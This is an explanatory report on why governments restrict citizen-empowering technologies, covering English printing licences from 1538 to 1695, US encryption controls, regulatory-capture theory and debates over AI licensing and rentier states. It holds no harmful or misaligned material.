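# Why governments restrict technologies that empower citizens, from printing licences to AI model controls

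## Why governments restrict technologies that empower citizens

Governments have licensed, weakened or banned communication technologies since private people first got hold of them. Rulers in early modern Europe decided who could run a printing press. The United States limited the spread of encryption in the late twentieth century, and many states now block websites and forbid the software that gets round the blocks. Since 2023, legislators and officials have also argued over who may train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, who may download them, and whose permission a developer needs before release. The people who wrote these rules could generally point to a real danger, but many of them also stood to gain from the restriction. The main difficulty of the subject is telling concern about the danger from self-interest.

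These technologies all have a citizen-empowering capability, meaning they let private people do something that only states or large organisations could do before. A printing press let one printer make pamphlets for thousands of readers, when copying on that scale had taken a roomful of scribes. Strong encryption, which nobody can break in practice without the key, gives two people with ordinary computers the secrecy that once required a government cipher office. An AI model that finds flaws in software lets a single programmer do work that used to need a team of security specialists.

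Printing presses, encryption and lists of software flaws also help criminals and enemies. A press that prints a reformer's pamphlet can print a forged proclamation or a foreign king's call to revolt. Encryption that protects a journalist's source can hide a kidnapper's instructions. A list of software flaws shows the owner what to repair and an attacker where to break in. Because the same features serve both uses, a government that takes the harm seriously has only crude options: it can ban the technology, license its users, weaken it for everyone, or wait and punish misuse.

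A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Requiring a licence to publish or release something is a prior restraint, because an official decides before the public sees it. Licences also determine who may compete, so they interest incumbents, the firms or groups that already hold a strong position and lose if newcomers enter. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or agency comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern.

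### What officials gain and lose

The most direct loss for a government is surveillance. Police and intelligence services depend on a few places where messages pass in readable form, such as a post office, a telephone exchange or a company's server. Encryption makes messages unreadable there. Ministers who want to track opponents will then ask for the same power as detectives who want to track murderers, often in the same words.

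Governments also restrict these technologies because they fear organised opposition. Discontented people are more of a threat to a ruler when they know how many others agree with them, and a press or a messaging service lets them find out. But a ruler who suppresses the media loses a source of information about lazy or corrupt officials. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* describes this trade-off for rulers who face no elections. Free media are harder than a secret service to draw into collusion with the officials they watch, but they also help citizens act together against the ruler. The published version, *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009), tested the idea on panel data, which follow the same countries over time. Media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially non-democratic ones. The paper's explanation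 is that a ruler with oil can tolerate incompetent officials.

Governments sometimes restrict a technology because it threatens the people who give them legitimacy. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) note in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to allow printing in Ottoman Turkish. In a 2012 article, they argue that the sultans relied on religious authorities for legitimacy, that mass printing would have undermined those authorities, and that the sultans allowed it in the eighteenth century once they had other sources of legitimacy. European rulers had stopped relying on the Church for legitimacy over a century before the press arrived, so they had less reason to block it.

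Money is a simpler motive. A ruler can sell the exclusive right to print, import or trade. The buyer recovers the price from customers and pursues unlicensed rivals at his own expense, so the ruler gets both revenue and enforcement. The Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, held a trade monopoly and also policed books. Established producers also seek restrictions without buying a monopoly. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the example of London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions.

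Fear of blame can lead officials to restrict a technology even when they have no financial interest in doing so. Suppose an official must decide whether to approve an AI model that finds software flaws. If she approves it and a thief uses it to rob a bank, the newspapers print her name. If she refuses, some hospital keeps running software with a flaw the model would have found, and nobody traces the later break-in to her refusal. Even a fair-minded official with no stake in any firm will therefore refuse too often. Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, listed "the cost of making a mistake" among the things regulators try to minimize, and thought it explained why they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone.

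The last incentive is to keep a technology from rival states. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals at home. When the technology is a file, letting citizens download it in effect makes it available to every foreign army, so a control aimed at foreigners also restricts the public at home.

Governments also face four pressures to let a technology spread. People with better tools produce more, and governments tax what they produce. A state that falls behind its neighbours in technology may lose a war to them, and in a democracy voters can remove a government that keeps something useful from them. Military competition does not ensure public access, because a ruler can adopt a technology for the army and still withhold it from the public. The Ottoman Empire, which adopted cannon quickly and printing late, fits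 this pattern.

### When a ruler blocks a technology

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) model these incentives in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. They argue that it makes sense for a powerful group to block an invention only if the invention would cost the group its power. The common explanation is that people block inventions that would lose them money, but such people seldom succeed. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, failed to stop them. A group strong enough to stop an invention should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds, which would leave the group richer. But if the invention would remove a ruler from power, nobody can credibly promise compensation, because the ruler would no longer have the means to enforce the promise.

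With two smaller terms set aside, the ruler blocks when

(q − s) × R > s × G

In this inequality, q is the ruler's chance of keeping power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after admitting it. R is the value of holding power, and G is the revenue the ruler can collect from the new technology while in office. The left side is the expected loss of power, and the right side is the ruler's expected share of the gains. The full version adds the profits the ruler already makes from the old technology, which favour blocking, and the direct cost of blocking, which counts against it. If R is 100, G is 30 and the ruler has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power either way, the left side is zero and the ruler admits the technology. If admitting it cuts that chance to 60 per cent, the left side is 30 and the right side is 18, so the ruler blocks it.

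Their evidence comes from railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian Empire had 501 km and the Habsburg Empire 1,357 km. Landowners in all four stood to lose money from industry, but those in Britain and Germany expected to keep political control and did not resist. Russian and Habsburg landowners feared losing it, and Habsburg officials came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution", in the words of the historian Alexander Gerschenkron.

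In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers are most likely to block a new technology when they face moderate political competition. A ruler with strong rivals adopts the technology because voters or rebels will otherwise replace him with someone who does. A ruler whom nobody can remove also adopts it, and taxes it. Between these extremes, a ruler is safe as long as nothing changes but could lose power if something does.

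An example with invented numbers shows the middle region. Entrenchment is 0 when a challenger is as good as the incumbent, and it rises from there. In the model, a ruler who admits a technology survives with probability 0.5 plus entrenchment. A ruler who blocks it survives with probability 0.5 plus a multiple of entrenchment, minus the growth that citizens resent having missed. The multiple reflects the advantage a stable society gives to whoever already runs it. In this example the multiple is 3, growth is 10 per cent, and the ruler's revenue grows at the same rate. Probabilities are capped at 1.

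| Entrenchment | Survival if admitted | Survival if blocked | Expected revenue if admitted | Expected revenue if blocked | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | admits |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.045 | 1.00 | admits |

With these values the ruler blocks whenever entrenchment lies between about 0.08 and 0.41. A smaller gain from the technology widens the range.

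Foreign threats can also make rulers less likely to block new technology. Russia reversed its policy on industry after its defeat in the Crimean War, when staying backward had become more dangerous than industrialising. The historical evidence for the model is less persuasive than its logic. Acemoglu and Robinson place countries on the scale by historical judgement, and in the earlier paper they call their account of why Russia differed from Britain speculative. The model also predicts little blocking in countries where voters can easily change the government, yet these countries restrict technologies too. The economics of regulation explains their restrictions better.

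### Industries that ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that firms often seek out regulation. He wrote that regulation as a rule is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The state has a power to coerce that no firm has, and Stigler listed four things an industry can want from it: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing.

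Industries usually prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy, whereas a limit on entry keeps the benefit for existing firms. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Politicians defended the quotas as national defence. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits from restricting foreign oil.

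He also tested the theory on trucks. In the early 1930s, American states limited truck weights, and railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had an interest in low limits. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where rail hauls were long and trucks therefore competed less, where farmers owned many trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more openly, allowing trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station but 7,000 if they served two or more.

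An industry can get its way even when consumers outnumber it, because a few producers, each with a lot at stake, can organise, while millions of consumers who lose a few dollars each do not. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this explanation to the economist Mancur Olson. The argument became known as "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

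In its strongest form the theory claims too much, which another ProMarket essay lists first among the article's weaknesses. Road quality also mattered in the trucking result, and good roads are a public reason for allowing heavier trucks. The largest firms don't always win either. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms had votes in Congress out of proportion to their output. A milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman holds up better. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. How far compliance costs favour large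 firms in the digital economy is an empirical question.

Yandle noticed that industries that benefit from regulation can have allies who support it on moral grounds. He had joined a White House council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it and that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in abolishing expensive rules. He called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign openly for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because people who cannot buy a legal drink on Sunday buy an illegal one. The Baptists provide the public justification, and officials get a rule that is easy to administer.

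The moral campaigners in Yandle's story are sincere, and they may be right. Drink can do harm even if bootleggers profit from restrictions on it, and an AI company that would gain from a licensing law may still be right about the danger. But bootleggers do affect the form of the rule. Many measures could reduce drunkenness, and the coalition settles on one that leaves them in business.

### Whether AI revenue makes citizens less necessary

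Most of the pressures that favour citizens exist because the state needs their taxes, their work and their service in the army. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. It compares artificial general intelligence (AI able to do virtually any human job) with oil. Rentier states, which are funded by income from a resource rather than by taxes on their people, have little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens do not add to the oil revenue. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position, except that its resource would not run out.

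*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments depend on their citizens for more than money. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders. Most government functions, from tax collection to public order, also rely on voluntary compliance, which citizens can withdraw. Automated policing, surveillance and administration would weaken both checks. Nobody would have to plan this, since each ministry would adopt AI because it worked better.

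In an extended version of the political-losers model, Acemoglu and Robinson add a rent that does not grow with citizens' output, such as income from land or minerals, and find that it makes rulers more likely to block new technology. If the ruler in the last row of the table, at 0.45, drew four-fifths of revenue from such a source, a 10 per cent rise in citizens' output would add only 2 per cent to revenue. Expected revenue from admitting the technology would fall from 1.045 to 0.97, below the 1.00 from blocking it, so the ruler would block a technology they would otherwise have allowed.

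The main objection is that citizens would still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. The usual example is Norway, where about 30 per cent of state revenue comes from oil and the national oil fund holds over $300,000 per inhabitant. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that scenarios of gradual decline leave out organised resistance.

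Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and that few countries can copy that. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but become easier for governments to ignore. The evidence from oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no resource curse in data from 1800 to 2006. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found a pronounced one since about 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. Outcomes still vary widely between countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were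 still at 109. The research that Drago and Laine draw on attributes Oman's welfare state to threats of revolt, so its example is less reassuring if AI makes revolt harder.

The argument is stronger as an account of incentives than as a forecast. Corporate taxes of every kind made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, so governments are still far from relying mainly on taxes from AI companies. AI also differs from oil in a way that favours the public for now, because AI companies earn part of their income by selling AI services to ordinary people. A government that taxes those companies therefore loses money when it cuts off public access.

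### Five questions for comparing episodes

Motive can seldom be proved because, as Yandle's coalition shows, a sincere official and a self-interested one can write the same rule and defend it with the same speech. Most governments contain both. Internal papers help where they survive, but officials write many of them with later readers in mind. Stigler's method with the oil quotas, which was to ask whether a cheaper rule would have met the stated purpose, gives better evidence. It still isn't proof, because a clumsy rule may come from haste or from a regulator's preference for rules that are easy to enforce.

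The form of a rule is easier to establish than the reasons for it, and the form determines what later officials can do with the rule. This report uses five questions to compare the episodes, from printing licences to AI models. A rule can do badly on all five even if the people who wrote it were honest.

1. Who decides, and by what published standard? With a published standard, an outsider can check whether like cases got like treatment. Without one, an official can refuse a critic and approve a friend on the same grounds.
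2. Who is exempt, the state included? If a capability is dangerous in private hands, an exemption for ministries or favoured firms needs a reason of its own.
3. What does an entrant pay compared with an incumbent? The price includes staff and delay as well as fees. A $1 million audit takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, and a ten-thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.
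4. Can the person refused contest the decision? An appeal counts for something only if it goes to someone independent of the official who refused, and soon enough for the answer to matter.
5. Does the rule expire? *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that powers which states take in an emergency tend to outlast it, and proposes clauses that end them automatically. Yandle gives the reason to write such a clause at the start: a rule is the product of an expensive political bargain, and those who paid for it will defend it.

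## Printing licences and the Stationers' Company, 1485 to 1712

England licensed its printers, with interruptions, from 1538 to 1695. The Crown wanted to keep heresy and sedition out of print, and the Stationers' Company wanted to stop others from printing its members' books. For much of that time, a single set of rules served both purposes. The five questions above can be answered fairly directly from the surviving petitions, statutes and parliamentary papers.

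### The charter and the bargain

In 1538, before the Stationers' Company had a royal charter, Henry VIII forbade anyone to print a book without first getting a licence (Ronan Deazley, *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, 2008). The Stationers, whose guild dated from 1403, asked for a charter in 1542 and received one from Queen Mary in 1557. After that, only members could print for sale in England, apart from people who held a royal patent, which gave them the sole right to print a particular book or class of books. A member who wanted to publish something got the wardens' permission and entered the title in the Company's register, after which no other member could print it. This right never expired, and authors could not hold it because they did not belong to the Company.

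The 1557 charter gave the Stationers' Company a monopoly, but the Crown got little policing in return. Many historians have read the charter as an exchange of monopoly for censorship, because Mary's preamble complained of seditious and heretical books. Deazley's *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008) gives good reasons to doubt this. A year later Mary had to issue another proclamation against the same kinds of books. Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if she saw it as a working means of censorship. Of about 1,600 titles entered in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty had an official licence.

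By 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable books, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and school texts. Francis Flower, who held the patent on the Latin grammar, was not a printer and leased it out for £100 a year. John Wolfe led a revolt within the trade. His group printed the patented books and argued that the Queen could not forbid anyone to print a lawful book. He went to prison in 1582. He dropped the argument when the Company made him a member and gave him a share in one of the patents.

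In February 1586 the printer Robert Bourne told the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, that printing patents raised prices and lowered quality. The patent holders replied in May with a petition to the Queen's council. They argued first that nobody would pay an author if a rival could reprint the book for nothing. They then argued that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, but "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided." According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), this was the first time the stationers presented themselves as guardians of the press.

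Seven weeks later the Star Chamber issued a decree that gave them most of what they wanted. Press owners had to register with the Company, and nobody could set up a press outside London except at Oxford and Cambridge. New presses had to stand idle until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London judged that the number of printers had fallen far enough. The wardens could smash illegal presses, and anyone who broke the Company's internal rules now answered to a royal court.

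Elizabeth had her own reasons to restrict printing, having issued seven proclamations against dangerous books between 1570 and 1583 during bitter disputes with Puritans and Catholics. The lawyer William Lambarde had drafted a plan for a licensing board of twelve people, only three of them clergymen. Archbishop Whitgift proposed instead that he and the Bishop of London hold the licensing power, and the Queen chose his plan.

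In 1637, another Star Chamber decree set the number of master printers at twenty and extended licensing to everything they printed. According to British History Online's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, the archbishop and the bishop, who did much of the licensing, were among those who advised on the text. When Parliament abolished the court in 1641, the system collapsed. The Company petitioned Parliament in April 1643, and in June Parliament, by then at war with the king, restored licensing and the register by order. The poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644). He argued that licensers would suppress good books through ignorance, and that the state should instead require printers to put their names on books, and punish harmful books after publication. Opponents of licensing repeated both points for fifty years.

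### The Licensing Act of 1662

The wartime press laws lost their force when the monarchy returned in 1660. Charles II's secretary of state told the Commons that the liberty of the press had been a great cause of the civil war, and asked them to pass a new press law quickly. The Licensing Act became law nine days later, in 1662.

*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* (British History Online) divided licensing by subject. The Lord Chancellor and chief judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the Earl Marshal approved heraldry. Everything else, from divinity to medicine, went to the archbishop and the Bishop of London, or to the university chancellors for books printed at Oxford and Cambridge. The licenser had to certify that a book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church, the government or good manners. The Act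 provided no appeal against a refusal.

The Licensing Act of 1662 controlled who could print. As printers died or left, the trade was to shrink to twenty master printers and four makers of type, besides the royal and university printers. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London chose every replacement. Each printer gave a bond of £300, promising to print only licensed books, and could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Stationers' Company. Carpenters and smiths had to tell the Company before they made parts for a press. The Act barred printers from the trade for three years for a first offence and for life for a second.

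Most of the clauses had a use for each side.

| Rule | Use to the Crown | Use to the Company |
|---|---|---|
| Every title goes in the Company's register before printing | A record of new books and their owners | Sole right to print the title |
| Twenty master printers at most | Fewer shops to watch | Fewer competitors |
| No imports of books in English; other foreign books enter only through London | A barrier to pamphlets by exiles | No cheap Dutch editions |
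| Company wardens may search shops with a constable | Searchers who know the trade | A way to find pirated copies |

Anyone who printed a book that belonged to someone else owed six shillings and eightpence a copy, half to the king and half to the owner. Treadwell (2002), in *The stationers and the printing acts*, describes the Act as a mixture of the interests of its two main sponsors and those of groups, and even individuals, who had lobbied the committee. One clause exempted a single stationer, John Streater, from the Act's restrictions on printing. The Act also protected peers, whose houses could be searched only with a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state.

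### How well the Act worked

The Crown soon doubted that it could rely on the Stationers' Company to police printing. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, pointed out in 1663 that the Company had not fined one bookseller for seditious printing since the king's return. He thought it foolish to put a trade in charge of catching its own members. The government made him Surveyor of the Press, with his own powers to license and search. The ordinary printers, whom the booksellers dominated, saw the same failure as a reason to petition for a separate company with its own monopoly, and they hinted that without one they might have to make a living by printing treason.

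Few books went through the licensers. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 known items that London's printers issued in 1668 and found a licence of any kind on 52. Nipps (2014) estimates in *Cum privilegio* that London had perhaps three times the permitted number of presses in the years after the Act. The licensers received no salary for reading, and one, Edmund Bohun, complained of having to read for six or eight hours a day.

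But the government could still use an Act that most printers ignored. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, follows Treadwell in arguing that ministers never meant to license every book. Because nearly everyone lacked a licence, ministers could prosecute the lack of one when they disliked a publication for other reasons. The searches worked in a similar way. Francis Smith, a stationer, claimed that officials had imprisoned him forty times in twenty-four years, eighteen of those times on general warrants, which named no particular offence. Printers seem to have obeyed the limits on where they could work more than the licensing rules. According to Kazan, nobody set up a press outside London, York, Oxford and Cambridge while the Act was in force.

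Parliament had let the Act lapse once before, in 1679, when the Whigs were campaigning in print to keep the king's Catholic brother, James, off the throne. By March 1681 England had twenty-three periodicals. Charles II fought back with trials, proclamations and L'Estrange's own newspaper, and by August 1684 only four were left. So a king could suppress most of the press without a licensing law. James II revived the Act in 1685 anyway, and used his control of the press to promote Catholic books and seize Anglican ones.

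### Why Parliament let it lapse in 1695

After James lost his throne in 1688, the new government kept the Act, but licensing caused trouble for both parties in Parliament. One licenser, James Fraser, lost the post after offending the Tories. His successor Bohun, a Tory, lost it within months, in January 1693, for approving a tract claiming that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. Weeks later the Commons renewed the Act for a short term, by 99 votes to 80.

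The trade was also divided. In *Reasons humbly offered to be considered before the Act for Printing*, independent printers and booksellers argued that the Company's powers raised the price of books and impoverished most of its members, and that the limits on printers drove work to Holland. *Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, a reply that Kazan attributes to James Harrington, argued that the press needed "both Encouragement and Restraint". It claimed that the limits kept English printers better paid than Dutch ones and kept Dutch books from flooding the country.

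The philosopher John Locke had complained about the Company for years to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. In the winter of 1694 he sent Clarke a clause-by-clause memorandum on the Act. More than half of it dealt with the Company's monopoly of the ancient Latin authors. Its members printed them badly, charged "excessive rates" and kept out better foreign editions. Locke thought it absurd for anyone to own the work of writers who had died before printing existed, and suggested that a publisher's right should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. He also thought the exemption of peers and private houses from searches existed in name only, because a secretary of state could sign an order overriding it on the pretext of looking for unlicensed books.

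Locke also objected to censorship itself. The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and he warned that a licenser might one day decide that the motion of the earth was heretical. He saw no reason why a man should not print whatever he could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards as he would for speech.

In February 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a list of expiring laws to renew, without a vote count. Clarke brought in a replacement with no compulsory licensing. The Lords put the old Act back on the list, and on 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing, reproduced in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. Several concern the Company, which could block innocent books by refusing to register them, or enter other people's books as its own. Others concern absurdities in the Act. A customs officer could not open a package of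 books until a stationer and a scholar arrived, yet he could not know that it held books until he opened it. Licensers could charge what they liked, since the Act set no fee. The fifteenth reason was that if James II had still been king, nobody would have counted books against Catholicism as offensive. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May.

Macaulay, the Victorian historian, admired the end of licensing but thought the Commons had brought it about by accident. He found that their reasons dealt only with matters of detail and did not address whether unlicensed printing was good for society. J. P. Kenyon likewise attributes the change to grievances against the Company "rather than any abstract love of freedom", and Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) endorses his judgement. Raymond Astbury emphasises Locke's influence, and Geoff Kemp argues that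 people of the time understood the end of licensing as liberty of the press.

Trade grievances fill most of the list, but it was written to persuade the House of Lords, where the bishops sat, and complaints about the booksellers were a safer argument there than a defence of heretics. In private, Clarke and his ally John Freke told Locke that their bill gave "absolute Liberty for the printing every thing that is Lawful to Speak". So Clarke, who presented the case against the Act in the Commons, did care about the principle of free printing, but it is much harder to say how many other members did.

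The Act's ineffectiveness also mattered. The first of the eighteen reasons is that the Act had failed at its stated purpose and that the common law could punish seditious authors without it. The Crown had tested the second point in 1693, when it prosecuted William Anderton for treason and executed him after he printed pamphlets for the exiled James II.

The Commons considered the old Licensing Act and deliberately rejected it, so distraction only partly explains why the Act lapsed in 1695. The House was busy that April. On the day it approved its reasons for rejecting the Act, it also dealt with a bribery inquiry into the East India Company and taxes for the war with France, and this workload may be why Clarke's replacement bill died with the session. But nine press bills came before Parliament between 1695 and 1710, and none passed the Commons. When Clarke and Robert Harley tried again in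 November 1695, the Stationers' Company wanted its privileges back, the Church wanted more protection and the Crown wanted to keep its patents, and no bill could satisfy all three.

Most of the arguments used in 1695 were decades old, so something else must have made members receptive to them. Kazan points first to a change in attitudes to royal monopolies. The king's judges had upheld the East India Company's monopoly in 1685, but after the revolution the courts ruled against the Royal African Company's. Parliament controlled the king's income and did not want to leave him privileges to sell. This fits the eighteen reasons well, since the second questions the Crown's right to grant printing patents. Kazan also argues that the Bank of England, founded in 1694, needed a freer press because its 1,268 subscribers wanted reliable news about the government's debts. The timing lends this some support,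 but none of the eighteen reasons mentions banks or public credit.

### Newspapers, copyright and the stamp duty

Printing expanded as soon as the Act expired. A printer was at work in Bristol that same month, and others followed in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. London went from about 50 presses in 1695 to 150 in 1705. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but three rivals appeared before the end of 1695, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. The war and nine general elections between 1695 and 1713 would have raised the demand for news under any law, so the Act's expiry does not account for all of this growth. Its clearest effect was the opening of presses in provincial towns, which the Act had forbidden.

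Frequent elections also made licensing harder to bring back, because each party could expect to be out of power within a few years and subject to the other's licenser. Daniel Defoe warned in a 1704 essay, reprinted by Renascence Editions, that a licence office makes the press "a slave to a Party". Harley, now a leading minister, then paid Defoe to put the government's case in print and prosecuted only selected opponents.

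The Company lost its legal monopoly when the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, and spent the next fifteen years asking Parliament for another. Appeals to public order no longer worked, so the booksellers began to argue that protection would help authors and encourage learning. In 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law. It gave authors, or whoever bought their rights, fourteen years of control over a new book and another fourteen if the author was still alive. Owners of the rights to books already in print got twenty-one years. The booksellers had a legal right again, but it was now temporary, anyone could own it, and it did not depend on a censor's approval.

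The government used a tax as a substitute for licensing. From August 1712 every newspaper owed a stamp duty of a halfpenny on a half-sheet and a penny on a full sheet, plus a shilling for each advertisement. Queen Anne had complained to Parliament about libels that January, and Harley's ministry, which introduced the duty, also needed money for the war. The duty required no licenser to judge content, and it fell hardest on cheap papers with poor readers. Several closed within weeks. *The Spectator* doubled its price and stopped publication in December. Publishers soon avoided the duty by printing papers of one and a half sheets, which counted as pamphlets and were charged a small fixed sum however many copies they sold. Parliament closed that gap in 1725 and kept a newspaper duty until 1855.

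### Comparisons outside England

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin explain the Ottoman delay in printing in terms of tax revenue. Subjects who accepted the sultan's right to rule were cheaper to tax, so a press that weakened the religious scholars who supported his legitimacy would have cost him more than he could hope to earn from taxing books. Guns did not threaten this revenue. The model also fits the sultans' tolerance of minority presses, which did not threaten the Muslim scholars. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenian printers from 1567.

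According to many histories, Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I confirmed the ban in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found no good evidence for either decree. Nobody has produced the text of one, and the story goes back to European writers such as the French traveller André Thevet, who published in 1584, about a century after the supposed ban. If there was no ban, the long delay in printing in Ottoman Turkish may owe more to weak demand, or to readers and scribes who were content with manuscripts, than to a sultan's calculation. İbrahim Müteferrika's career supports both views. In 1727 he obtained the sultan's permission to print in Ottoman Turkish, but it excluded religious works, as the legitimacy model would predict. Even with permission, he had issued only seventeen titles by the early 1740s.

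Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, digitised the Catholic Church's sixteenth-century lists of forbidden books, including their authors, printers and places of printing. They found that the bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors, and that censorship was associated with a slower spread of knowledge and slower city growth. The effect on banned authors is the more secure result, because the lists name them and their output can be compared before and after the bans. The effect on city growth is harder to establish, because the Inquisition, religious war and the flight of Protestants affected many of the same places in the same decades.

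In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), Dittmar and Seabold found that German-speaking cities with more competing printers before the Reformation went on to print more Protestant work and were more likely to adopt Protestant laws. Cities already drawn to new ideas might have attracted more printers, so the economists also looked at printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition for reasons that usually had nothing to do with local religion. This is better evidence of cause than simply comparing cities, although a printer's death also removed his own opinions and skills from the trade. The finding is relevant to L'Estrange's belief that the way to control what people printed was to limit how many people could print. Sixteenth-century Germany differed greatly from Restoration London, but the result suggests that the cap on master printers could have shaped English books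 even in years when hardly anyone applied for a licence.

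## Encryption controls in the United States, 1975 to 2000

Encryption is harder to police than the illegal printing presses Roger L'Estrange hunted, which were heavy, noisy and hard to move. It is a mathematical procedure, and anyone who has read a good description of one can write a program to carry it out. This mattered little in the United States before the 1970s, because knowledge of encryption was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Over the next twenty-five years the government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption outside government, mainly by controlling exports. It dropped most of those controls in January 2000.

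### Academic research and the NSA

Older encryption systems required the sender and the receiver to share a secret key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can write to each other in secret even if others are tapping the line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon built a working system, known as RSA. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

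In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing work on cryptography could break arms export regulations. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was lawful, but he told Hellman that if a court convicted him, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Because a tenured professor could survive a prosecution better than students could, Hellman presented his two students' papers himself at a symposium that October, and nobody was prosecuted.

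The next year, the Patent Office ordered the inventors of two devices to keep them secret. George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and three engineers in Seattle had applied to patent a cheap voice scrambler. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his invention to anyone but federal agents. His order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. After protests in the press, the government withdrew it in June 1978 and lifted the Seattle order in October.

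Inman then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The NSA's own internal history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". He settled for a voluntary scheme, recommended by a study group of academics around 1981, in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and could ignore its advice. The agency objected to two of the first 46 or so papers and settled both cases with their authors. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented because he thought the scheme would become compulsory. The NSA worried that a breakthrough might be published despite the scheme. Inman recalled that the arrangement fell apart after about a decade, although the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still running, with few requests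 for changes. The scheme restrained very little. The agency was still relying on requests in 2026, when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

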